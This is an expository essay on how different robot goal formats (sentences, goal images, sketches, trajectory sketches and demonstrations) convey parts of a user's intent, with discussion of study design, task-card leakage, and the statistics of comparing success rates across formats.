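# Measuring how much user intent different robot goal formats convey

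## Robot goal formats and the parts of a user's intent

Goal specification is the part of robotics that studies how people tell robots what to do. Engineers program every motion of a production-line robot in advance, but in a home or hospital the orders change constantly and the people giving them are rarely programmers. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that act on spoken or written commands, describes the dependence on experts as one obstacle to the spread of general-purpose robots. Researchers have responded with robots that accept a sentence, a photograph, a drawing or a demonstration of the task. It is still unclear which of these formats conveys a person's intent best, partly because the answer depends on which parts of that intent one counts.

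Such a robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and a goal into robot motions. The policy takes in the latest images and the goal, outputs a small movement of the arm and gripper, receives new images of the result, and repeats this loop until the robot stops. Roboticists write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid g, o_1, \dots, o_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the goal $g$ and the images $o_1, \dots, o_t$ so far. Including $g$ among the inputs is called goal conditioning, and it lets one policy do many jobs in the same kitchen. A rollout is one attempt by the robot to carry out one goal.

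Most of these policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through thousands of tasks, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the motions those people made. Each recording needs a goal, which researchers often add afterward. For instance, the last camera frame can serve as a picture of the goal. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) ran such frames through a network that converts photographs into line drawings. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), whose system is called RT-Trajectory, projected the recorded path of the gripper onto the camera image. Both policies therefore learned from computer-generated sketches and then had to handle sketches drawn by people.

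### The five formats

A goal format is the kind of input used to give a robot its goal. A specification is one message in a format, such as one sentence or one drawing.

In the language format, the person types or speaks an instruction. Yao and colleagues value language for being compact and easy to edit, since a new task needs new words but no new pictures.

A goal image shows how the scene should look at the end of the task. Somebody usually has to arrange that scene before photographing it. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this often means doing the task by hand, which removes much of the reason to use a robot. They tried images from the internet instead. *ImageInThat* (2025) describes another alternative, a prototype in which people instruct the robot by directly manipulating an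 image.

A goal sketch is a person's drawing of how the scene should look at the end. Sundaresan and colleagues collected sketches made with a stylus on a tablet, as black outlines with optional colour. The person drawing could leave out objects irrelevant to the task.

A trajectory sketch is a path over a camera image that shows how the robot's hand should move, whereas a goal sketch shows where things should end up. In the interface that Gu and colleagues built, the user draws the path by dragging a mouse across the robot's current camera view, clicks to mark where the gripper should close or open, and can set a height at chosen points on the line.

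For a demonstration, the person performs the task, either with their own hands on video or by steering the robot's arm.

Recent systems combine several goal formats. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy whose prompt can include a sentence, pictures of the near future, and labels for speed and for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a user intervene while the robot is working, with a drawn trace, a target point or a coarse direction such as "left".

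### Four parts of what a user wants

Suppose a user wants a robot to put a mug beside the kettle. The robot should hold the mug by its handle and should not pass over the laptop on the way. The mug's exact angle does not matter. The user's intent includes all four of these parts.

The end state is how the scene should be when the robot has finished, here with the mug beside the kettle. The means is how the user wants the task done, here by gripping the handle, though it could also be a path, an order of steps or a speed. A side constraint is something that must not happen along the way, here carrying a mug over a laptop. Latitude is whatever the user does not care about and leaves to the robot, here the mug's angle.

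*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides instructions more coarsely, into "What-level" instructions, which name the task, and "How-level" instructions, which cover everything else that can help the robot perform it. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy built on a network that already handles images and text.) The How-level category includes both the handle grip and the laptop rule, although the grip specifies one way of doing the job and the rule only excludes some routes. The laptop rule is also the hardest of the four parts to check afterwards, because a photograph of the mug beside the kettle looks the same whichever route the mug took.

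Latitude is worth measuring because a robot that pursues details nobody asked for can do harm. Sundaresan and colleagues observed that a policy given goal images sometimes kept regrasping objects to match the image exactly, which disturbed the scene.

The table below goes through the mug example for a typical specification in each format.

| Format | End state: beside the kettle | Means: by the handle | Side constraint: not over the laptop | Latitude: any angle |
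|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language ("put the mug beside the kettle") | Present; which side and how far stay open | Absent unless the person adds it | Absent unless the person adds it | Open, by omission |
| Goal image | Exact, along with everything else in the frame | Absent, unless the gripper is still on the handle in the picture | Absent | Lost: the picture shows one angle |
| Goal sketch | Approximate position | Absent | Absent | Lost if the drawing includes the handle |
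| Trajectory sketch | Only the point where the path ends | A grip point, if the marker sits on the handle | One route clear of the laptop, no rule | Open: the line has no mug angle |
| Demonstration | Exact | Visible | One route clear of the laptop, no rule | Lost: the mug lands at one angle |

Language is the only format that can convey all four parts in full, but people rarely write all four down. The short sentence in the table correctly omits the angle but mistakenly omits the handle, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which omission is the mistake.

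Pictures have the opposite problem of including details the user may not care about. A photograph doesn't show which details are unimportant, so the mug's angle, the crumbs on the counter and the light from the window seem to matter as much as the mug's position. A sketch is better because the person can leave out the crumbs. But a drawing of a mug with a handle also shows which way the handle points, so someone who wants to leave the angle open has to draw a plain cylinder.

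A trajectory sketch leaves depth ambiguous. Gu and colleagues note that a 2D line on a camera image does not show whether the arm should move higher or further away. A line that crosses the laptop might mean a hand passing above it, or a raised hand passing in front. Their interface uses height labels to resolve this. The line also cannot express a prohibition. The policy makes its best effort to follow the path, and Gu and colleagues list as future work a way to mark regions where it must follow strictly, such as near fragile objects.

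A demonstration contains the most detail but makes the person's reasons the least clear. If the person steers the mug in a wide arc around the laptop, they might be protecting the laptop, or their elbow might have been in the way. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses this ambiguity with a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a table near a laptop and a person. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers from the difference which object the demonstrator had in mind, so "stay away" can mean the laptop after one demonstration and the table after another. End states are ambiguous in the same way, since one demonstration with the mug does not show whether the kettle matters or only that spot on the counter. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) studies tasks of this sort, in which an instruction may identify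 a container by its colour or position, and the instruction and the demonstration can each clarify the other.

### Two axes, and where they mislead

Gu and colleagues arrange goal formats along two axes, one from under-specified to over-specified and the other from describing only the end state to describing every state on the way there. They place language on the under-specified side because many different final scenes would satisfy "pick can". A goal image over-specifies the end state, since it fixes the whole scene, background included, and a full video over-specifies the entire motion. Their trajectory sketch is meant to sit between the extremes, describing the course of the motion but only coarsely. Sundaresan and colleagues similarly argue that a goal sketch is more exact than a sentence and less cluttered than a photograph.

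This describes typical messages fairly well, but the formats themselves less well. In their introduction, Sundaresan and colleagues describe a user who finds "put the utensils on the table" too loose and resorts to "put the fork 2cm to the right of the plate", which is more precise than most sketches. Their sketches ranged from freehand outlines that did not keep the perspective of the scene to coloured drawings traced over the photograph, and the freehand ones can be quite vague about distance. Goal images vary too. An internet picture of a different kitchen, with a different mug beside a different kettle, is a loose specification even though every pixel in it is definite.

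A specification is under-specified when it leaves open something the user cares about, and over-specified when it fixes something the user does not care about. Both terms therefore depend on what the user wants as well as on the message. "Put the mug beside the kettle" omits nothing if the user wants only that, and a photograph with the mug at one exact angle does not over-specify the mug's placement for someone dressing a shop window. One message can also err in both directions. The demonstration with the wide arc fixes an angle the user does not care about and fails to convey the rule the user does care about. A single position on the first axis hides this, so it makes more sense to judge each part of the intent separately.

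The second axis has exceptions too. Park and colleagues use plain language to describe the course of a motion, as in the instruction "grasp the carrot by its green end". Ai and colleagues instead convey the manner of execution with images of the near future from the robot's wrist cameras, which show the gripper's position best. Yao and colleagues conclude that language should convey *what* the robot should do, and images or video *how precisely* to do it. This division works for geometry, such as the angle at which a plug goes into a socket, but it works badly for the mug, where the handle and the laptop are both matters of how and a few words cover them better than a picture. The same survey lists prohibitions and modifiers like "slowly" among the strengths of language.

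The format mostly determines which parts of a user's intent are easy to express. A few limits do seem real, though. A photograph cannot express a prohibition, and a flat line has no height until someone adds it.

### Three places where intent gets lost

Suppose the mug ends up beside the kettle but the robot carried it by the rim. At least three different histories could lead there.

Intent can be lost in the specification when the user leaves a detail out of the instruction. Ai and colleagues give the example "open the fridge door", which leaves open how the arm should grasp the handle, and they use their near-future images to supply such details. At run time, however, a generative model produces those images from the camera view and the same short instruction. The image shows a likely grasp but gives no evidence of which grasp this user wanted, so it doesn't help a user with an unusual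 preference.

Intent can also be lost when the policy interprets the instruction, as when a person writes "by the handle" and the policy ignores it. The current policies that Park and colleagues tested did not reliably follow How-level instructions, and they suspect the training data is the cause. A standard robot dataset pairs one sentence with a whole recording of reaching, grasping and carrying, so the policy can learn to treat language as a label for the task and take everything else from the camera. Policies can even choose the wrong object. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept a scene fixed while changing the instruction to name a different visible object, and the policies mostly went for the object from the original task.

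Zou and colleagues' system has an explicit setting for how much the robot follows the user's input rather than the policy's learned behavior. One module turns the user's trace or point into a complete draft motion, which the policy then refines. With the setting at 0, the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at 1, the user's input has no influence. The system raises the value step by step after each input because the trace or point specifies only part of the motion and the policy is better at fine movements. Finishing the task therefore requires giving up some of the user's guidance.

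The remaining possibility is that the policy aimed for the handle and the gripper missed, so the loss was in physical execution. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark about robot failures, has a very similar example, in which the gripper approaches the right mug, closes beside its handle and grasps nothing. Its annotators distinguish this execution failure from planning failures, where the robot picks an unsuitable target or does the steps in the wrong order. They label only observable behaviour, not causes inside the policy, and have a separate label for failures whose decisive moment is out of view.

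These losses do not simply add up, because a policy can also make up for an omission by luck. If the people who recorded the training data always picked up mugs by the handle, the robot will probably do so too, whatever the instruction. A user who wanted the mug held that way will be satisfied even if the instruction didn't mention the handle. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for whole tasks, where a policy can succeed while barely using the instruction if the scene allows only one sensible task.

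Most measures give a single result for the person's wording, the policy's reading of it and the gripper's aim. Checking that the mug stands beside the kettle, for example, doesn't separate the three, and it doesn't test the grip. Some recent studies partly separate them. Guo and colleagues give one score for whether the robot went for the right object, waypoint or step, and another for whether it physically completed the action. Zou and colleagues count how often the motion followed the user's input, judging only the directions that the input specified, and report task progress separately. Both methods judge the robot against the message it received. If the user cared about the handle but never mentioned it, neither the intent score nor the count will fall, and the omission will go unnoticed unless somebody has asked the user about it.

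## Recording what the user wants before the robot acts

Researchers can tell that a user forgot to mention a detail, such as a handle, only if they have a record that the user wanted it. That record is the reference intent, and the study scores the robot against it. It has to be separate from the specification the user gives the robot, because comparing the specification with itself would never reveal an omission.

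Researchers have four main ways to get a reference intent. They can take the last frame of a recorded robot episode, stage a scene and photograph it, write down the correct steps, or let participants choose a task and then interview them about it.

### Hindsight labelling

Using a recording's last frame as the goal takes almost no extra work, because the recording already exists. Roboticists call this hindsight labelling, since they choose the goal after the event. Sundaresan and colleagues applied a version of it to about 80,000 recordings.

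1. Start with one episode, a recording of a person steering the robot through a task. It contains the camera images $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and the motions $a_1, \dots, a_T$.
2. Drop the written instruction that came with the episode.
3. Take the last image and declare it the goal, so that $g = o_T$. For a sketch policy, run that image through the network that turns photographs into drawings.
4. Attach the same $g$ to every step of the episode.
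5. Train the policy by imitation, maximising $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid g, o_1, \dots, o_t)$ over all episodes.

Gu and colleagues made their trajectory labels from the whole recording by projecting the path of the gripper's centre onto the camera image. The line's colour shows time and, in one version, height. Circles mark where the gripper closed on something or let it go.

Using the final frame of a recorded motion as its goal is a sensible way to train a policy, because the frame accurately shows where the motion led and the policy has to learn that connection. Problems arise when the frame is treated as a record of what someone wanted.

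Suppose a person steering the arm sets the mug beside the kettle with its handle towards the wall, and brushes a spoon aside on the way. The goal is a copy of the episode's last frame, so it includes the handle's angle and the spoon's new position, and the episode matches it perfectly. If the mug had toppled over, the goal would have been a toppled mug. Both research groups assumed that their training demonstrations were successful, which should exclude most toppled mugs, but an episode can succeed at "put the mug beside the kettle" and still contain a displaced spoon.

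Using the final image as the goal discards the means entirely. If one person grips the mug by the handle and another by the rim, and the final images look the same, the two episodes get the same goal. It also discards side constraints, so a policy trained on one route over the laptop and another around it learns that both are correct for the same image. Latitude is lost because each image fixes details the user may not care about. Thirty recordings with the mug at thirty angles produce thirty goals, each with its own exact angle. Someone looking through the whole collection could guess that the angle doesn't matter, but no single goal shows this.

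Trajectory labels record more of how a task is done, since they include the path and the grip points. They omit the hand's orientation because the line follows only the gripper's centre. They also include every detour, including unintended ones.

Hindsight frames can also end up as goals at test time. Gu and colleagues compared their policy with a baseline that needed goal images, in scenes where the robot had never worked. For each scene, they drew a trajectory sketch, tried it on a separate trajectory policy, and redrew it until the robot succeeded or they reached the limit on attempts. The last frame of the saved episode became the baseline's goal image, so the baseline had to reproduce whatever arrangement the trajectory policy had left. When every attempt failed, they saved the final sketch. By the same rule, the goal image would then show the end of a failed attempt, and the baseline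 would have been penalised for matching it.

### Intent that somebody chose

A staged photograph is better in one respect, because a person arranged the objects on purpose. Sundaresan and colleagues worked from a catalogue of such scenes. But the photograph still shows only the final state, so it leaves out the route, the grip and what the robot must not do. The intent also comes from the experimenters, who know what their robot can do.

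A list of correct steps can include things that a photograph of the finished task doesn't show, such as rinsing a bowl before putting it away. *ImageInThat* used such a list, written in advance by two experimenters, to count errors in participants' instructions. Any step a participant gave that wasn't on the list counted as an error. That makes sense if the participant has strayed from the task, but a person who likes fruit washed before it goes in the bowl would also be marked wrong unless the experimenters had thought to allow it.

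In the remaining method, participants decide what the robot should do, and the researchers ask them what they chose. *ImageInThat* included a freeform task and a closing interview but did not use them for this purpose. The freeform task came after the scored tasks so that people could try features left out of the comparison, and the interview was about the two interfaces.

When participants choose their own goals, the best time to record the reference intent is probably after they finish the specification and before the robot moves. If the interviewer asks about the handle and the laptop before the participant writes or draws anything, the questions will remind the participant to mention them. If the interviewer waits until the robot has finished, the participant will have seen the result and may decide it was what they wanted all along.

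Asking a user "does the angle matter?" can create a preference they did not have before. Showing them several photographs of possible results and asking which are acceptable seems less risky. A user who accepts a mug at four different angles is flexible about the angle, whatever they would have said if asked directly.

When participants choose their own tasks, one may want a cup moved ten centimetres while another wants the dishes done, so a difference in scores between formats could come from the tasks. Having each participant convey the same wish in every format removes this problem but creates a smaller one. A person who has already put the wish into a sentence has worked out its details before starting to draw, which is a reason to vary the order of the formats.

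### Leakage from the task card

Researchers who want all participants to attempt the same task have to tell them what it is, usually with a task card. The card can cause leakage by giving participants who use one format part of the answer. If it reads "put the mug beside the kettle", participants in the language condition can copy the sentence and get a perfect score, while those in the sketch condition have to turn it into a picture and will get some of it wrong. A photograph on the card reverses the advantage, because the sketchers can copy it while the writers have to work out which details are supposed to matter.

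Research on augmented reality has measured how strong this effect can be. In *The Impacts of Referent Display on Gesture and Speech Elicitation*, Williams and Ortega compared two studies with nearly the same design. In both, participants proposed hand gestures and spoken commands for manipulating virtual objects, such as moving, turning or enlarging them. One study presented each action as text and the other as an animation. When participants saw text, their spoken proposals directly mirrored it 69.36% of the time on average. Some of that mirroring would happen without the text, since many people would also say "move left" on seeing an object move left. Even so, Williams and Ortega concluded that text prompts heavily biased speech.

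Gestures changed much less. Williams and Ortega compared them using the agreement rate, the share of all possible pairs of participants who proposed the same gesture for a command:

$$AR(r) = \frac{\sum_i \binom{|P_i|}{2}}{\binom{|P|}{2}}$$

Here $P$ is the set of all proposals for command $r$, and each $P_i$ is a group of equivalent proposals. For 16 of the 17 commands, the rates in the two studies differed by 0.18 or less. The exception was "select", which had a rate of 0.84 for text and 0.09 for animation, perhaps because selecting an object causes little visible change.

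Robot studies also collect sketches from people who can already see the finished scene. For the line sketches that Sundaresan and colleagues used for testing, people drew on a semi-transparent canvas laid over the goal photograph. For the freehand sketches, they drew on a blank canvas next to the photograph. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug in a real kitchen has no such photograph, because the mug hasn't moved yet. Sundaresan and colleagues argue that the robot's current camera view is usually available as a guide. That view helps with objects that stay where they are, such as the counter and the kettle, but the user would still have to place the mug by eye.

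The table shows which formats different kinds of task card are likely to help.

| What the participant gets | Formats with a head start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | Language | The participant can copy it |
| A photograph of the finished scene, from the robot's camera | Goal image, goal sketch | The participant can hand it back or trace it |
| A video of somebody doing the task | Demonstration, trajectory sketch | The participant can imitate the motion or trace the hand |
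| Scenes before and after, from another viewpoint | Goal sketch, slightly | Positions are visible, but tracing no longer works |
| No card; the participant chooses | None from the card | Researchers must find out the wish by asking |

### Showing the effect and asking for the command

Human-computer interaction researchers have a standard method, the elicitation study, for keeping their own vocabulary out of people's answers. Wobbrock, Morris and Wilson (2009) used it in *User-Defined Gestures for Surface Computing* to find out which hand gestures people would naturally use on a touch-sensitive table. They showed each participant the effect of a command, such as a field of objects sliding across the table. The software then put the objects back, and the participant made a gesture they thought would cause that effect. Twenty people did this for 27 commands, once with one hand and once with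 two, which gave 1,080 gestures.

Wobbrock and colleagues deliberately used a table that didn't try to recognise gestures, so that no gesture could fail and people would not adjust their behaviour to the machine's limits. They also questioned participants in a debriefing and found that people often touched the table with several fingers while thinking of the touch as a single point of contact. The touch records alone would not have shown this. Some earlier systems gave different meanings to one, two, three and five fingers, but most users did not mean anything by the number of fingers they used.

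A robot version could show a participant the counter before and after the task, reset it, and ask for a sentence, a sketch or a path. Copying the 2009 procedure exactly would be a mistake, however, because a recorded voice named and described each command before the animation. Participants can't repeat those words in a gesture, but they could if one of the formats were language, so the voice would matter much more. Williams and Ortega point to earlier studies of a television web browser, in which participants both saw and heard each command. For some commands, such as "go back", the most common spoken proposal was the exact wording participants had heard.

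Before-and-after scenes show the end state but not the route. An animation can add the route, but like any demonstration, it leaves the reason for the route unclear. One fix would be to show two clips, one where the mug crosses the laptop and one where it goes around, and mark the unacceptable one. Participants would learn the rule without reading a sentence they could copy. Any such prompt would still convey an intent that the experimenters made up.

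None of the three robot studies in this section scored people against goals of their own. Gu et al. and Sundaresan et al. also did not use elicitation for their test sketches. People drew them using a goal photograph or repeated attempts on a robot.

### Who writes the specification

Gu and colleagues wrote their own specifications and became skilled at it over their allotted trials, a process they call prompt engineering. They found, for example, that drawing a path that rises above the target and then comes down works better for placing an object on a high shelf. A newcomer would have no reason to draw that extra peak. The researchers tuned the sketches on one policy and tested them on others trained from different random seeds, so the sketches did not exploit the quirks of a single network, though they could still exploit quirks that all the networks shared. The results show what the format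 can do when experts draw the sketches, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work for a first-time user.

Sundaresan and colleagues used one trained annotator for their main tests, which keeps the drawing style constant but leaves open whether the policy has learned only that person's style. They checked this with 30 sketches by six other people and found no significant drop in how well the results matched the drawings. However, all six traced goal photographs, and only for the task of moving one object near another. The check therefore covers differences in how people trace, but not in where they would have put the object or how accurately they would have drawn its size on a blank page.

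Newcomers are closest to the eventual users, but researchers define "newcomer" differently. The ten participants in *ImageInThat* came from university and professional networks and averaged about 26 years old. They rated their familiarity with instructing robots at 4.1 out of 7 on average, but ratings varied widely. Each watched a video tutorial and briefly tried both interfaces before starting. Wobbrock and colleagues were much stricter. They recruited from the general public and took no computer scientists or interface designers, and none of their participants had ever used an iPhone or a similar device. The group averaged 43 years old and included a steelworker and a restaurant host.

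Newcomers to robots are more familiar with some goal formats than others. Almost everyone has given instructions in words for most of their life, but hardly anyone has drawn a path for a robot's hand. A study that records only first attempts therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of prior experience. Letting participants practise with the robot would narrow the gap, but they would also learn which inputs the policy handles well and adapt what they write and draw to suit it. Researchers could record each participant's specification of the same reference intent twice, before any contact with the robot and again after practice.

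## Measuring task success under the same policy, data and scenes

The most common way to judge a written or drawn goal specification is to let the robot act on it and see whether it completes the task. The success rate is the fraction of attempted rollouts that succeed. To compare formats, researchers try to change only the goal. They train a separate policy for each format, using the same network design and the same recordings, but label the recordings with a different kind of goal each time. They then test every policy from the same starting scenes.

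The scenes have to match because a mug at the edge of the counter is harder to grasp than one in the middle, so a format tested on easier scenes would look better than it is. Gu and colleagues saved a photograph of each starting scene from the robot's head camera and moved the objects back to match it before running each policy.

### Seven skills the robot had never practised

In that 2023 experiment, Gu and colleagues used about 73,000 recordings of a robot arm handling 17 kitchen items for training. The recordings covered eight skills, such as picking up an object, moving it near another and opening a drawer. They tested seven other skills: putting fruit into an unfamiliar container, standing an object up and moving it, moving an object inside a drawer, restocking a drawer at a given spot, picking an object off a chair, folding a towel and turning an office chair.

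The test compared five policies. Two followed trajectory sketches, one with height information and one without, and a third with the same network design used goal images. The other two, RT-1 and RT-2, followed sentences. The trajectory policies build on RT-1's design. RT-2 was also trained on internet images paired with questions and answers, so it differs from the trajectory and goal-image policies in training data as well as goal format.

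| Goal format | Reported success | Count that fits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory sketch with heights | 67% | 39 of 58 | 54% to 78% |
| Trajectory sketch, flat | 50% | 29 of 58 | 38% to 62% |
| Goal image | 26% | 15 of 58, doubtful | 16% to 38% |
| Language (RT-1) | 16.7% | 9 of 54 | 9% to 29% |
| Language (RT-2) | 11.1% | 6 of 54 | 5% to 22% |

Gu and colleagues report 64 trials per policy, but their appendix lists only 58 scenes, and neither number fits all five results. These discrepancies don't change the order of the formats. With 64 trials, 16.7% would mean 10.7 successes. Multiplying each skill's success rate by its number of scenes gives 39 and 29 successes out of 58 for the trajectory policies, which match the reported 67% and 50%. The language results fit 9 and 6 successes out of 54, perhaps because those policies had six office-chair trials instead of ten. The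 goal-image result is harder to reconstruct. Its per-skill rates average about 23% when weighted by number of scenes, and one of them, 17% for a skill with eight scenes, doesn't match any whole number of successes.

The 17-point gap between the two trajectory policies comes entirely from the two skills that involve chairs, where the flat line failed all 18 times and the line with heights succeeded 10 times. For picking objects off a chair, Gu and colleagues attribute the flat line's failures to its missing height. On the other five skills, the policies tie at 29 successes out of 40, so the gap depends on which skills a study tests. The goal-image policy did far worse overall but succeeded in half of its attempts at the office chair.

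The researchers had also refined the sketches by trial and error, and they describe no similar search for better sentences.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

A success rate from 58 rollouts is an estimate of what the policy would do over many more. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to put bounds on a rate from a small sample. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ rollouts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the bounds are

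$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. RT-1 folded none of its four towels, and for that result the simple formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%. The Wilson interval extends from 0% to almost 50%, since a policy that succeeds almost half the time could plausibly fail four times in a row.

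When comparing formats, the interval around the difference in success rates matters more than the interval around each rate. The flat trajectory sketch beat the goal image by 24 points, with an interval from about 7 to 41, so that result is fairly reliable. The goal image beat RT-1 by 9 points, with an interval from 6 points behind to 24 ahead. Adding heights gave a 17-point advantage, with an interval that just reaches zero.

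Smaller gaps need far more rollouts. Suppose one format really succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. With $n$ rollouts for each, the difference a study observes will scatter around 10 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.6 \cdot 0.4)/n}$. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which requires the true gap to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors wide. Solving for $n$ gives

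$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.6 \cdot 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so a study needs roughly 390 rollouts per format, or nearly 2,000 for five formats. With only 58 per format, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more above a 50% success rate.

Using the same scenes for every format can reduce the number of scenes needed to detect a difference. That number depends on how often one format succeeds where the other fails. If the outcomes were unrelated, two formats with success rates of 50% and 60% would have different outcomes on half the scenes. If their outcomes differ on only 30%, because hard scenes are hard for both, about 230 scenes are enough. This analysis requires results for each scene, but studies often publish only averages.

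The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent, and ten pushes at the same office chair are not. If a policy has misjudged the height of the chair, it will probably fail all ten times. Statisticians correct for this with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of rollouts per skill and $\rho$ is how strongly outcomes within a skill go together. For 58 rollouts over seven skills, a moderate $\rho$ of 0.3 leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent rollouts. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow as statements about new skills in general.

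Success rates also vary by chance between training runs. *MUTEX* (Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu, 2023) trained a policy that accepts six kinds of goal from three different random seeds, and ran 2,000 simulated rollouts per format for each training run. With that many rollouts, chance during the rollouts accounts for only about one percentage point, but the success rate for goal images was 61.6% with a spread of 6.4 points either way. Most of the uncertainty came from the training runs, so 390 rollouts with a single trained network would give a precise estimate of that network's success rate but much less information about the goal format.

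### Why new motions favour a drawn path

"Fold towel from bottom right" is a new kind of instruction for a policy that has only seen instructions for eight skills. The motion is much more familiar, because the gripper closes on a corner, lifts it, carries it across and lets go, much as it would with a can. A line drawn for folding the towel therefore resembles lines the trajectory policy has already followed.

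Gu and colleagues checked this by finding the ten training motions most similar to each test rollout, as measured by the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither moving backwards. For new skills, the nearest training motions mostly came from skills with other names. For instance, turning the office chair sometimes looked like moving one object near another. The matches were far from perfect, and many test motions were further from the training data than motions for familiar skills were. The height at which the gripper first touched something also differed, and a difference of a few centimetres is enough to make it miss.

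The language policies' failure on all their towels is poor evidence that the sentence failed to convey the intent, since a human helper would understand it immediately. The policies had never learned what folding looks like. A test on new skills shows which format lets a policy reuse what it has learned. This is useful to a robotics company, but measuring how much a sentence conveys also requires tasks on which the language policy is competent.

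A person who draws a path also does part of the robot's planning by choosing where to grip the towel, which way to carry it and where to let go. A policy given a sentence has to determine all three itself. Some of the trajectory policy's success is therefore due to the person's planning.

### What training adds to the score

The clearest evidence that task success depends on more than the goal comes from giving the same goal to different controllers. Gu and colleagues filmed people picking up objects, extracted the path of the hand and gave it to their two trajectory policies and to a simple planner that moved the robot's hand along the path. The planner picked up the object 42% of the time, while the trajectory policies succeeded 94% and 100% of the time because they could adjust to what the camera showed. On a drawer-opening task with paths written by a language model, the planner did better,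 at 71% against 60%.

Training can also decide which format looks best. In 2022, Cui and colleagues compared photographs, internet pictures, drawings and text using networks that nobody had trained for robot goals. Their main measure involved no robot motion. The researchers took a collection of images from simulated kitchen tasks and tried to find the ones that satisfied a goal. The best network, CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, converted each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, written $\psi$. They then scored every image $X_t$ by comparing the change since the start of the task with the change the user asked for:

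$$\cos\big(\psi(X_t) - \psi(X_0),\; \psi(G_f) - \psi(G_0)\big)$$

Here $X_0$ is the starting scene, and $G_0$ and $G_f$ show or describe the object before and after, such as a closed and an open microwave. Each format's score was the share of the 25 highest-ranked images that satisfied the goal. Photographs from the same scene scored 90.8%, internet pictures 60.7%, drawings 41.9% and text 9.8%. Picking images at random would have given 11.4%.

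The network couldn't connect words like "open the microwave" to images of a simulated kitchen, so its poor results with text don't show that the words convey little about what a person wants. It had similar trouble with drawings, and its success rates ranged from 0% for one cabinet door to 98% for another. In a harder version that mixed all the tasks together in one collection, success fell to 16.7% with drawings and to zero with text.

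Later work seems to contradict this. On straightforward tasks, a policy that Sundaresan and colleagues trained on computer-generated sketches performed about as well with drawings as a comparable policy did with photographs. Training probably explains much of the conflict, since drawings didn't become more informative between 2022 and 2024. Differences in the drawings and tasks may also contribute. The 2022 drawings came from a general collection of pictures, whereas people traced many of the later ones over a photograph of the finished scene. The 2022 study also tested image retrieval, while the later one tested robot control. A clean test would score the same network on one set of drawings before and after sketch training.

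Shah and colleagues come closer to a clean test, because they trained the same network design both as separate policies, each on a single goal format, and as one shared policy on all six. In training, the shared policy had to fill in hidden parts of one goal using the others, and a second stage moved its internal representation of every format closer to that of the video. The test goals used new wordings and pictures, but the tasks were ones from training.

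| Goal format | Simulation, single-format policy | Simulation, shared policy | Real robot, single-format policy | Real robot, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal | 41.7% | 50.1% | 52% | 64% |
| Written step-by-step instructions | 39.9% | 53.0% | 48% | 58% |
| Goal image | 58.7% | 61.6% | 42% | 62% |
| Video demonstration | 62.0% | 63.2% | 52% | 64% |
| Spoken goal | 22.3% | 40.9% | 32% | 50% |
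| Spoken step-by-step instructions | 28.4% | 46.0% | 46% | 60% |

Spoken and written goals can contain the same words, and the recordings were synthesised without background noise. In simulation, policies trained on a single format still succeeded almost twice as often with written goals as with spoken ones. Training on all six formats together nearly doubled the success rate for speech, although the goals conveyed the same information as before.

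The ranking of the formats isn't stable either. With single-format policies, goal images were 17 points ahead of written goals in simulation and 10 points behind on the real robot. The real-robot figures come from 50 rollouts per format, ten for each of five tasks, so the 42% for goal images could plausibly be between 29% and 56%. Also, the demonstrations in simulation were recordings of a person steering the simulated robot, while those in the real world showed a human hand.

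Giving the shared policy a goal in more than one format at once didn't help. It succeeded 59.2% of the time with a written goal and a goal image, slightly less often than with the image alone, and 60.1% of the time with all six formats. Shah and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned everything that could transfer between formats. A simpler reason to expect a ceiling is that the goal only had to identify one of 100 familiar tasks, which a short sentence can do. Once the policy has picked the right task, more description can't raise the success rate much, and the remaining failures come mostly from misreading the goal or moving badly.

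They also counted the rollouts in which the robot competently did the wrong task, such as picking up and placing a different object. This happened in 85 of 240 trials with single-format policies and in 40 of 240 with the shared policy. This count is better for comparing formats than the success rate, because it excludes failures caused by clumsy grasps. But it combines all the formats, so it can't show which of them caused the most misunderstandings.

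### Policies that accept several formats

When one policy accepts several goal formats, they can be compared on the same trained network. *Octo* (2024) describes an open-source policy that takes either a sentence or a goal image. On a small robot arm called the WidowX, its success rate was 25% higher with goal images. The test covered two tasks with ten trials each, so if the figure means percentage points, the difference is five trials out of 20. The paper explains that goal images probably give more information about how to achieve the task, but an image of the finished scene shows where things end up and very little about how to get them there.

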